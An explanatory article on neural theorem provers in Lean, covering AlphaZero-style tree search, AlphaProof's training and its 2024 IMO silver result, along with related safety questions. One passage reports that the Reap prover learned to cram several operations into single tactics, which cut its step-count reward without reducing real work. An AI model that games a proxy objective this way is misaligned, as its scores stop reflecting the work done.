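# Formal theorem provers at the Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026, and whether proof search is goal-directed

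## Lean, proof search and the Mathematical Olympiad

A formal theorem prover is a program that writes mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for a second program to check every step. Allen Newell and other pioneers of artificial intelligence first tried to make computers prove theorems in the 1950s (Chen and Jiang, 2026, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*). Between 2024 and 2026, provers that combine neural networks with the proof language Lean went from a silver-medal score to a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for secondary-school students. These provers also bear on the AI safety question of whether a program that searches for an acceptable proof is pursuing a goal.

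### The competition

Romania hosted the first International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 1959, with seven countries. The 2026 contest in Shanghai drew 666 contestants in 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). A country sends up to six contestants, all under 20 and none yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive days, with four and a half hours for the three problems in each. IMO's *Regulations* bar books, calculators and computers from the room. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (counting and arranging), geometry and number theory, and every answer must include a complete proof.

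Each of the six problems is marked from zero to seven in whole numbers, so the maximum score is 42. The host country brings in markers from all over the world, who agree each mark with the leaders of the contestant's team and give credit for partial progress. That credit can decide a medal. In 2026 one member of the British team solved three problems completely, which earned 21 points, enough for bronze. Five more points for partial progress on the other three problems raised the medal to silver. A prover that works in Lean either solves a problem completely or earns nothing for it, so its score normally rises in steps of seven.

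Roughly half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3. The jury therefore sets new medal thresholds every year, which vary with the difficulty of the problems. The figures below come from IMO's *Results* for 2024 and 2025 and from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) for 2026.

| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
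| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

Four complete solutions make 28 points, which was one point short of gold in 2024 and 2026 and the minimum for silver in 2025. About one contestant in ten took gold in 2024 and 2025. A perfect score of 42 is much rarer. According to the IMO, a few students out of more than 600 achieve it each year, and in some years only one or none.

### Lean and its kernel

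Lean, which dates from 2013, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the software checks that the proof establishes the theorem. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Lean appeals to mathematicians because it saves them the labour of checking and rechecking their work by hand.

Work on a problem starts with a formal statement, which is the problem rewritten in Lean's notation. Both the statement and the proof can draw on Mathlib, a shared library that already contains much of standard mathematics. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, and 770 contributors.

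Most proofs in Lean consist of tactics, which are commands that act on the proof state. The proof state is the list of goals still to be proved, each with the facts available for proving it. According to *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, a tactic either fails or succeeds by replacing a goal with zero or more new goals, called subgoals. If there are no subgoals, the original goal is finished.

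The tactics assemble a proof object, and a small core program, the kernel, checks it from scratch. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check that they are correct. This separation matters for AI because a sound kernel rejects a wrong proof even if a tactic has a bug or a neural network chose the tactic for no good reason. In machine learning terms, the kernel is a verifier, a program that automatically decides whether an output counts as a success.

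The Lean tactic "sorry" closes any goal, but with a warning. Users can sketch an argument by laying out its main steps, putting "sorry" under each, and filling the gaps later. Because "sorry" relies on an axiom that can prove anything, the Lean documentation excludes it from finished proofs. A theorem can also inherit a "sorry" from an earlier result it uses, so a careful check includes listing every axiom the proof depends on.

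If the proof passes and the list is clean, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean's developers distinguish this from the question of what the statement means, which the kernel cannot settle. If somebody mistranslated the English problem, the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The kernel also has bugs. The July release notes of Lean (2026) describe a repaired bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any theorem, and the September notes of Lean (2026) describe three more, which OpenAI's Daniel Selsam found with the company's internal models. Those three need a deliberately constructed input, so ordinary users are unlikely to trigger them by accident. As a further safeguard, programmers have written independent kernels, including one in Rust and one in Lean itself. A presentation by Lean (2026) argues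 for running several, because a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

### A proof, state by state

The statement "if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true" is one of the simplest theorems. In Lean, ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies". A short proof using commands from Lean's *Tactics* is as follows.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : (p ∧ q) → (q ∧ p) := by
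  intro both
  constructor
  exact both.right
  exact both.left
```

The first line is the formal statement and the rest is the proof. The table shows the proof state after each tactic. Labeled known facts are to the left of the ⊢ sign, and what remains to be proved is to the right.

| Tactic | Goals remaining |
|---|---|
| (start) | ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p |
| intro both | both : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p |
| constructor | both : p ∧ q ⊢ q <br> both : p ∧ q ⊢ p |
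| exact both.right | both : p ∧ q ⊢ p |
| exact both.left | none |

The tactic "intro" assumes the "if" part and labels it "both". "Constructor" then splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p. Each "exact" closes one goal by supplying a fact that matches it. The first uses the right half of the assumption (q), and the second uses the left half (p).

Another tactic, "cases", could have broken the assumption into its two halves before "constructor" split the goal, and the kernel would have accepted that proof too. A prover can therefore choose among tactics for a goal, any one of which may be enough, but it must close every subgoal that the chosen tactic produces. Computer scientists call this an AND/OR structure, with OR across the tactics available for a goal and AND across the subgoals of a tactic.

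The AND half makes a search computationally demanding, because one unprovable subgoal rules out a tactic even if the other subgoals are easy. A legal step can produce such a subgoal. For example, Lean has a tactic that replaces a particular number with an arbitrary one. Applying it to the 3 in 2 + 3 = 5 changes the goal to 2 + x = 5 for every x, which is false. Lean reports no error, and any further work a program does on that goal is wasted.

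### Policy, value and tree search

The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the length of a proof, so no program can try them all. Chess and Go pose the same difficulty, and the modern way of handling it comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero's neural network, which has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability based on how promising it looks at first sight. The value estimates the final result from the current position, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

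The program uses these two numbers to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations as a branching tree and concentrates on the better branches. AlphaZero's version, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each point in a line, it favours moves with a high policy probability, moves that have led to high-value positions, and moves it has rarely tried. Favouring rarely tried moves keeps it from settling on one move too early. When the simulations end, the program chooses its real move according to how often the search visited each candidate.

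AlphaZero acquired its policy and value by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward. It began with random play, knew only the rules, and played against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, v the value the network had predicted, p its policy, and π the move probabilities that came out of the search. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the policy towards the verdict of the search, which is usually better than the network's first impression because it has looked ahead. (The third merely keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.) A better policy then makes the next search better, and so on round the loop.

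AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarises a fuller evaluation in which the program won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. The same algorithm also beat the strongest programs in Go and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a general method could also be strong.

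### Provers before 2024

A proof looks a good deal like a game for one player, with tactics as moves and a finished proof as the win. Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, put the idea into practice in a logic much simpler than Lean's. In the most basic setting their prover, rlCoP, received a reward of 1 for a finished proof and 0 for anything else. By default, though, an unfinished proof earned partial credit, equal to 0.95 raised to the power of the number of goals still open, and in later versions a learned value took the place of this rule. The prover chose each step by the largest value of

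w/n + c · p · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the step, w the total reward that followed, p the policy's probability for it, N the number of visits to the state before the step, and c a constant. The first part favours steps that have done well, and the second favours steps to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

The rlCoP experiments measured the effect of each component on 2,003 problems, with a cap of 200,000 inference steps. Random choice proved 434 problems. Tree search with the goal-counting rule and no learning proved 770, fewer than the 876 that a conventional prover managed under the same cap. Adding a learned policy raised the best result to 1,087, and learning both policy and value raised it to 1,235. The learned parts of rlCoP were statistical models over hand-designed features, because the neural networks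 that the team tried did no better and ran more slowly.

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) introduced GPT-f, a language model of the same family as today's chatbots. It wrote proof steps for Metamath, an older proof language, and set a new record on Metamath's library. Two years later, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, mostly at Meta, built HyperTree Proof Search, which follows AlphaZero more closely and also works in Lean. Their paper, *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, explains why the method for games has to be changed for proofs. A chess position allows a limited number of moves, but a goal has infinitely many possible tactics, so a language model has to propose a sample. If every tactic in the sample fails, the failures give no information about where to look next. A prover also has to prove every subgoal, while AlphaZero can concentrate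 on its opponent's most likely replies.

Their search therefore explores all of a tactic's subgoals at once. It scores a proved goal as 1 and a goal with no workable tactic as 0. For other goals, the value network estimates the probability that a proof can be found. A tactic's score is the product of its subgoals' scores, so two subgoals at 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.18, which is worse than a single subgoal at 0.4. Multiplying the scores assumes that the subgoals are independent, which the team acknowledges is a simplification.

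Lample and colleagues' prover could not start from random play, since a random string of characters is practically never a valid tactic. They first trained it on human proofs, including about 24,000 theorems from Mathlib, and only then let it learn from its own searches. It proved 65.4% of held-out Metamath theorems, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f. After practising on those same theorems without seeing their proofs, it proved 82.6%. The gain over GPT-f was smaller in Lean. The prover solved 41% of the test half of miniF2F, a collection of competition-style problems, within 64 attempts, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f.

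Tree-search provers interest safety researchers because their search is open to inspection. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns systems that choose actions because of the outcomes those actions lead to, and it is hard to tell whether an ordinary language model does this internally. Programmers wrote the prover's search, and anyone with the code can inspect the tree and the scores. The program tries tactics until the kernel accepts a proof or the computing budget runs out. Whether that makes it goal-directed depends on the definition. Its criterion for success is fixed, and it is narrower than what a mathematician wants because any proof the kernel accepts will satisfy it. Lean's developers are cautious about what such a search may produce, and their advice on checking proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as code written to deceive the user.

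## AlphaProof, 2022 to 2024: learning to search for Lean proofs

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's prover for Lean. It combines a policy, a value estimate and tree search, as AlphaZero does, and it trained on about 80 million formal statements that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical prose. DeepMind announced the system in July 2024, after it had contributed to a silver-medal score at that year's IMO. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, with a supplement that lists the network, search and training settings.

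An academic team has since built Reap, an open prover that follows AlphaProof's general design. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the prover's search rules as explicit formulas and reports experiments on how training changes the search. Reap is smaller than AlphaProof and differs in some details, but most of its search constants are the same.

### Proving as a task with a reward

Chen and Jiang describe how AlphaProof turns proving into a reinforcement learning task. Each state is Lean's current proof state, written as text. Each action is a tactic, also text, so the network can write anything from a one-word command to a long line that calls several automatic procedures. A tactic always has the same result in a given state, so the program can return to any earlier state and try a different tactic.

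Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. Finishing a proof earns no extra reward and only stops further penalties.

When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. The proof of "if p and q, then q and p" in the previous section therefore scores −3, although it has four tactics. "Intro" and "constructor" each subtract one, and the two "exact" steps together subtract one because they are on separate branches of length one.

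The rule measures a proof's depth and ignores its total length. A tactic that leaves ten subgoals, each needing four more tactics, scores no worse than one that leaves a single such subgoal, although the first proof is about eight times as long. HyperTree Proof Search lowered a tactic's score for every doubtful subgoal, whereas AlphaProof lowers it only if an extra subgoal is harder than the hardest one already there.

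### A million problems, 80 million statements

A prover that learns by trial and error needs problems to practise on but not their solutions, because Lean checks its proofs. Too few problems were already written in Lean, so DeepMind fine-tuned a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to translate them from natural language. According to Chen and Jiang, the model turned about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into about 80 million formal statements. The team tested this translation, called autoformalization, internally on fifty IMO problems and fifty from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates.

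A faulty translation can still be useful for training. For example, a positive number plus its reciprocal is always at least 2. If the translator leaves out the word "positive", the Lean statement covers every real number and is false, since −1 plus its reciprocal is −2. But the statement is still precise, and a prover can practise by refuting it. Other mistakes produce true statements that nobody intended, often easier than the original, and a prover can practise on those too. At a competition, however, only the intended problem counts.

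### The network

AlphaProof's network is a transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Its encoder reads the proof state and its decoder writes tactics. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists 18 encoder layers, 24 decoder layers and 3 billion parameters in total. Chen and Jiang's lecture notes list 30 billion parameters, but the layer sizes in the supplement give a total of about 3 billion. The network is small compared with the language models behind chatbots, which matters because one search may call it thousands of times.

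Besides generating tactics, the network estimates the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come. A value of −6 means that the longest branch of the remaining proof should take six tactics. The network outputs this estimate as a probability distribution over 64 bins, whereas AlphaZero's network output a single number.

Training began with 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, in 3 million steps of 4,096 passages each. If most passages filled the encoder's limit of 1,024 tokens, training went over this material about 40 times. The network then trained on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a human author had used there. This stage lasted only 500 steps, or about seven passes through the examples. Like Lample and colleagues' prover, the network learned from human proofs before its own.

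### The main training loop

From this point AlphaProof learned mostly from its own proofs. A central program, called the matchmaker in the supplement, sent formal statements to many copies of the prover in parallel. Each copy searched for a proof within a fixed budget, and if it succeeded, the steps of the proof became training examples for the network. Google DeepMind (2024) described the same cycle in its announcement of the system, saying that every verified proof strengthened the model for harder problems.

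The matchmaker chooses from 80 million statements, giving a weight of 1 to problems labelled interesting, 0.1 to undecided ones, 0.001 to those the prover has fully proved, and 0 to those it has disproved. Chen and Jiang explain "interesting" as covering problems that the prover has not solved, or solves only some of the time. Proved and disproved problems presumably get so little weight because the prover can learn little from a problem it solves on every attempt, and because a false statement has no proof to find.

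In half of its attempts, the prover tries to disprove the statement, which in Lean means proving its negation. The share is probably this high because mistranslation can make a statement false. Nobody has checked the 80 million statements by hand, and a prover that only looked for proofs would keep working on the false ones indefinitely. A disproof supplies training examples and also reduces the statement's weight to zero, so the prover stops attempting it. The drawback is that half of the attempts on a true statement cannot succeed.

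The matchmaker also sets the prover's search budget for each attempt, measured in simulations. A simulation is one pass down the search tree and back. The first attempt gets 250 simulations, and each failure multiplies the budget by 1.17, up to a cap of 16,000. The budget is about 1,200 after ten failures and about 5,800 after twenty, and it reaches the cap after the twenty-seventh. *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025), a set of notes on a post by AlphaProof's co-developer Julian Schrittwieser, explains that the budget starts small so that the prover can solve the easy problems early and not waste time on impossible ones.

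Measurements on Reap suggest that a small search budget solves nearly as many problems as a much larger one. With 32 separate searches per problem and 512 simulations per search, Reap solved 188 of the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F. It solved only seven more with sixteen times that budget. However, miniF2F is easier than the IMO, and Reap may have been unable to solve its hardest problems with any budget of roughly this size, so the result is weak evidence of how much AlphaProof gained from its larger searches.

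The network updates its parameters on batches of 4,096 examples. One tenth of the examples come from the human proofs in Mathlib, and the rest from a store of 60 million state-tactic pairs that the prover generated. Main training lasted a million such updates, or about 4 billion examples counting repeats. Wang and colleagues write the quantity that their version of this training reduces as

L = −λ₁ · log π(a | s) − λ₂ · log p(y | s)

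Here s is a proof state in a finished proof, a is the tactic used there, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigned to that tactic. The variable y is the number of tactics that then remained on the longest branch, and p(y | s) is the probability the value estimate assigned to that number. Training therefore makes successful tactics more probable and corrects the estimate of how many tactics remain. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance, and in AlphaProof they are 1 and 0.001.

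Reap's training differs from AlphaZero's in two ways because the task is different. Its policy learns to reproduce the tactics in finished proofs, whereas AlphaZero's learned to match the proportion of search visits each move had received. AlphaZero also learned from defeats as well as victories, since a game of chess always has a result, but Reap trains only on proofs that it completed and Lean confirmed, so its value estimate never receives a labelled example of a dead end. For an unprovable goal such as "2 + x = 5 for every x", the network can only extrapolate from goals that did have proofs.

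Much of Reap's strength comes from the loop. After learning from human proofs alone, it solved 134 of the 244 miniF2F problems within eight attempts. After five rounds of practice on about 25,000 competition problems, it solved 191. That practice took the equivalent of 60 days on one graphics processor. According to Chen and Jiang, AlphaProof's training took tens of thousands of days of computation on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

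### How the search chooses a tactic

A simulation starts at the theorem and moves down the tree, taking the branch with the highest score at each state, until it reaches a state that the network has not evaluated. There the policy proposes six tactics. Lean runs each one, and those that work become new branches. The network also estimates the value of the state, and the program passes this estimate back up the path to update the scores. The next simulation starts from the theorem again, using the updated scores.

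Six tactics are very few out of infinitely many possibilities, so AlphaProof can return to a state and ask for more. It does so sparingly, by a rule called progressive sampling. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the policy proposes another batch when

M ≤ C · N^0.6

where N is the number of times the search has visited the state, M the number of batches it has already drawn there, and C a constant. AlphaProof sets C at 0.01. If it applies the rule in the same form, a state gets its second batch only after about 2,150 visits and its third after about 6,800. In a first attempt, with 250 simulations, no state would ever get more than six candidates. If all six are bad, the search has no way forward from that state, and the matchmaker's next attempt has to start afresh with new samples. Reap sets C at 0.05 and draws its second batch after about 150 visits.

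Among the tactics already in the tree, Reap chooses the one with the highest value of

γ^(d − 1) + c(N) · P · √N / (1 + n)

In this formula, d is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish the proof by this route, counting the candidate itself and following the longest branch. The first part of the formula favours tactics closer to the end of the proof. Because the constant γ is 0.99, this part equals 1 for a tactic that finishes the proof at once and falls by about one per cent for every further tactic needed.

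The second part makes the search explore, as in rlCoP's formula. N is again the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of those visits that went on to this particular candidate, and P is the candidate's share of the policy's weight. The factor

c(N) = 0.001 + log((N + 3,201) / 3,200)

makes exploration stronger as the search goes on. Between 100 and 1,000 visits, c(N) · √N grows about 27-fold. A short search therefore follows the value estimates closely, and a long one increasingly checks the alternatives. AlphaProof's supplement lists the same three constants, 0.99, 0.001 and 3,200.

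The share P is close to the fraction of samples that led to a given proof state, and it depends only slightly on the policy's confidence. Before calculating P, Reap divides the logarithm of each tactic's probability by 150, so a tactic 500 times as probable as another gets only about 4% more weight. If the same tactic appears four times among the six samples, Reap adds its weight four times. It also adds together the weights of differently worded tactics that lead to the same proof state. AlphaProof divides by 200, which reduces the differences in weight further.

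The two programs score unvisited branches differently. Reap starts their first part at zero, so the search doesn't try them until the exploration part is large. AlphaProof's settings include a penalty of 32 for such branches. If this means 32 additional tactics, an unvisited branch keeps about 72% of the score it would otherwise have, and the search tries it sooner than in Reap.

When a tactic splits a goal, the search has to choose which subgoal to work on. For this choice, Reap replaces γ^(d − 1) with 1 − γ^(d − 1), which is larger for harder subgoals. Every subgoal needs a proof, and the longest proof determines the split's score, so working on the hardest subgoal gives the most information about whether the split was good. AlphaProof also takes the hardest subgoal first, but it multiplies the policy's weight by 64 at these points, which should spread the visits more evenly.

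Some subgoals depend on each other. Suppose the goal is to find a number that is negative and whose square is 4, and a tactic leaves the number blank for now. Two goals remain, one for each condition. A program that tackled them separately could fill the blank with 2 to satisfy one condition and −1 to satisfy the other. Reap therefore treats subgoals as independent only if they share no blanks, and otherwise keeps them together in one state.

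Once every branch of some route has closed, the program has a candidate proof. A prover can read the whole proof off the tree, whereas AlphaZero has to play one move, wait for its opponent and search again. Reap then replays the chosen tactics in order on the original theorem and has Lean check the result as usual, because a tactic can postpone an obligation without the search tree recording it.

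### A small tree, worked through

Suppose Reap has visited a theorem 100 times, and four of its six samples were tactic A and two were tactic B, so P is about 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Reap won't draw a second batch until about 150 visits. Tactic A leaves one goal, with an estimated five tactics to go. Tactic B splits the theorem into an easier subgoal, with an estimated three tactics to go, and a harder one, with four.

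Route A needs 1 + 5 = 6 tactics. Route B needs 1 + 4 = 5, because only the harder subgoal counts. If both subgoals counted, B would need 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 and A would look better. The table gives the scores at this point and after one more simulation.

| Visits so far | Tactic | Tactics needed (d) | 0.99^(d − 1) | Visits to tactic (n) | Exploration part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 6 | 0.9510 | 62 | 0.0034 | 0.9544 |
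| 100 | B | 5 | 0.9606 | 38 | 0.0027 | 0.9633 |
| 101 | A | 6 | 0.9510 | 62 | 0.0034 | 0.9544 |
| 101 | B | 6 | 0.9510 | 39 | 0.0027 | 0.9537 |

B has the higher score, so the next simulation follows that branch and then selects a subgoal. The harder subgoal has 20 visits and the easier one has 18. With equal weights, the harder subgoal scores 0.0316 and the easier one 0.0220, so the search continues with the harder one.

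There it reaches a new state, from which the network estimates that 24 more tactics are needed. The program adds one for the tactic that led there and passes −25 back to the harder subgoal, whose value is an average over visits. Twenty earlier visits averaged −4, so the new average is (20 × −4 − 25) / 21 = −5.

At the split, the program takes the worse of the two subgoals' values, −3 and −5, and passes −5 upwards. Tactic B subtracts one more, so the theorem receives −6. Both routes now appear to need six tactics, and the exploration part breaks the tie. A has had more visits than B, but the policy gives it twice as much weight, so A scores higher and the next simulation explores it.

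Averaging limited the effect on B. A single estimate of 25 tactics raised the subgoal's expected length only from four to five, so one pessimistic estimate cannot permanently rule out a branch. The scores are also very close together. At this stage, a difference of one tactic in the value estimate changes the score by about 0.01, which is several times the entire exploration term.

### What the system optimises, and where

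For a given formal statement, AlphaProof searches for a sequence of tactics that Lean accepts, and it prefers sequences whose longest branch has fewer tactics. This preference only guides the search, so an accepted proof can contain unnecessary steps. For example, one proof in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues evaluates an integral from the 2016 Putnam, and along the way it splits into two cases, one in which real numbers exist and one in which there are none. The second case closes immediately. The split adds a tactic and contributes nothing to the mathematics, but the proof is correct and Lean accepts it.

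The objective is written explicitly in the environment's code. Lean checks whether a proof is complete, regardless of its length. DeepMind added the penalty of one per tactic and the longest-branch rule, which determine what counts as a high total. Both apply to a single statement, so solving one problem adds nothing to the score on the next. The matchmaker, which the prover does not control, chooses the problems and budgets.

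The value network's parameters, by contrast, encode a forecast of the total reward, which the network learned from finished proofs. No line of its code specifies the objective. When the forecast is wrong, the search follows it instead of the true total reward until further simulations correct it.

The search code also encodes the objective. It adds one for every tactic on a path, takes the worst value at a split, and converts the result into a score. This part works even without learned value estimates. In an experiment on Reap, Wang and colleagues replaced every value estimate with zero and left the rest of the search unchanged. The prover still solved 193 miniF2F problems, compared with 195 before, and on the problems it solved both ways, its proofs were about one tactic longer on average. In Reap at least, the value network mainly affects how direct the proofs are, while the policy and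 the hand-written search provide most of the ability to find them.

The policy proposes tactics that resemble those in earlier successful proofs. It does not calculate cost, but the objective influences it through the selection of training examples. Late in Reap's training, the team made this selection stricter by keeping at most the two lowest-cost proofs of each theorem.

The number of tactics in a proof is an imperfect measure of the work involved, and training made it less accurate. On 151 problems that Reap could solve at every stage, the average proof fell from 21.7 steps to 5.2 during reinforcement learning, while the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and the median time Lean needed to run one rose from 12 milliseconds to 43. Part of the improvement was real, since the later proofs made better use of intermediate results. But the model had also learned to pack several operations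 into one tactic, which lowers the step count without reducing computation. Wang and colleagues suggest penalizing running time or tactic length in future.

AlphaProof's own proofs contain tactics of the same kind. In Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO, contestants had to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1 for positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1. AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. One introduces a standard inequality between weighted averages. The other calls "nlinarith", an automatic procedure that multiplies and adds known inequalities until it derives the desired one, and gives it a list of hints. By the count used in the reward, this proof is one tactic shorter than the proof that "p and q" implies "q and p".

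## The silver-medal result of July 2024

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems (1 and 6) and one number theory problem (2), and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem (4). Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems (3 and 5). Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. The gold-medal threshold was 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

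A contestant with the same four solutions would have won gold with one point of partial credit on problem 3 or 5. AlphaProof could not earn that point, because an unfinished Lean proof receives no credit. Without the geometry program, the score would have been 21 points, which is in the bronze range and one point short of silver.

Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the IMO's rules. Gowers has won an IMO gold medal and the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Myers won IMO gold twice and chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems.

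The most surprising of the four successes was problem 6, which only five contestants solved. It concerns functions on the rational numbers and asks for the smallest possible value of c. A solution needs two proofs, one that the proposed value is always large enough and one that no smaller value is.

### Time, translation and candidate answers

Contestants had four and a half hours for three problems, while DeepMind's programs took up to three days for one. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Reports differ on how long AlphaProof took to solve its three problems. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), which draws on a press briefing by AlphaProof's co-leader Thomas Hubert, reports that it solved one in minutes and the others in up to three days. Krywko (2025), in *DeepMind's latest*, writes that each took three days. If Axios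 is right, and only the two quick solutions had met the contest's time limit, the score would have been 14, two points below bronze.

People also translated the problems into formal language by hand, instead of leaving this to the model that had translated AlphaProof's training problems. The translators did not supply the answers. Problem 1, for example, asks for all real numbers α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

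is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users, confirmed that the formal statement had a blank where the answer belongs. Wieser worked on AlphaProof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who is formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, wrote in the same discussion that he would otherwise have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

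AlphaProof had help finding the answers to Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6, which required an answer as well as a proof. According to a passage of the *Nature* paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a then publicly available language model, hand-written examples and the ability to run Python programs. It generated hundreds of candidate answers, including the correct one for each of the four problems.

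AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. Many wrong answers are easy to eliminate. If one candidate for problem 1 were "all integers", α = 1 and n = 2 would disprove it, because 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2. The correct answer is "all even integers". Checking that even integers work is also easy. For example, α = 2 gives a sum of n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. Showing that no other real number works is harder.

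The correct answer to problem 5 did not lead to a proof. The problem asks for a strategy in a game. Wieser noted that simulating such a game can suggest a strategy, but the simulation proves nothing unless it covers every possible reply by the opponent.

### Learning during the contest

In the search described in the previous section, the network stays fixed while the program looks for a proof. At the IMO, DeepMind also kept training the network on practice problems derived from the contest problem. The *Nature* paper calls this test-time reinforcement learning.

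The first step is to generate variants of the target problem. In lecture slides on AlphaProof, Boulay, Moulin and Chai report hundreds of thousands of variants per problem, including simplifications, generalizations and related lemmas (smaller results that may help in the main proof). Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, gives examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit.

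An easier variant can contain part of the solution. If problem 1 allowed only integer values of α, the sum would be α · n(n + 1)/2, by the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. This is a multiple of n for every n exactly when α is even. A prover that has solved this variant has solved half of the original problem and must still rule out non-integers.

AlphaProof then runs its main training loop on these variants until it finds a full solution to the target problem or runs out of time.

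According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, each problem in this loop starts with a budget of 125 simulations, half as many as in main training, but the budget doubles after each failure instead of growing by 17%. It reaches 16,000 simulations after seven failures, compared with 27 in main training. A quarter of the training examples come from older material (human proofs in Mathlib and samples from main training), compared with a tenth before. The larger share presumably keeps the network from losing its general skills as it specialises.

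Rute argues that running more searches with the same network wastes effort because separate searches share no information. Even within one tree, two branches share only their opening steps. If the program fails on a certain kind of subgoal in one branch, it will probably fail on it in the next, after spending the same effort again. Training lets the program apply what worked on one goal wherever a similar goal comes up. Rute knew of only one earlier system, TacticZero, that used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem.

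The new weights may be temporary. Boulay and colleagues call the result a specialist model for the target problem, which suggests that AlphaProof started each problem from the same general network. If so, it could not use what it learned on problem 1 when working on problem 6.

### What more computing bought

The supplement reports how many problems AlphaProof solved with four different amounts of computing. The table shows the results on formal-IMO, DeepMind's collection of past IMO problems written in Lean. A TPU-minute is one minute of use of a single TPU, Google's AI chip.

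| Computing per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Test-time learning | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Test-time learning | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The last row represents 360,000 times as much computing as the first. The extra computing raised the share of algebra problems solved from under half to nearly three quarters, and roughly doubled the share in number theory. The share in combinatorics also nearly doubled, but AlphaProof still failed on four out of five of those problems, so its failure on the two unsolved problems of 2024 was typical.

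One likely reason is that combinatorics is awkward to write in Lean. A member of the AlphaProof team said in Wieser's discussion that people find both the problems and their solutions very hard to formalize. An instruction like "colour the squares of a board so that no two neighbours match" is clear to any contestant, but in Lean the board, the colouring and the neighbours all need definitions before the proof can begin.

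It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from test-time learning, because the third row differs from the second in method and also uses a hundred times as much computing. Algebra rose by 15 percentage points at this step, compared with 8 points from the earlier 360-fold increase in computing, which suggests that learning helped. But number theory rose by 23 points from the earlier increase and by 9 at this step.

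Better evidence comes from the undergraduate Putnam contest. In linear algebra, increasing search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours raised the solve rate only from 16.5% to 16.7%, whereas test-time learning raised it to 27.8% and then to 38.9%. But the figures for some subjects are erratic. In geometry, the solve rate rose from 4.3% to 39.5% with more search, then fell to 30.0% with test-time learning, so a single subject can't settle the question.

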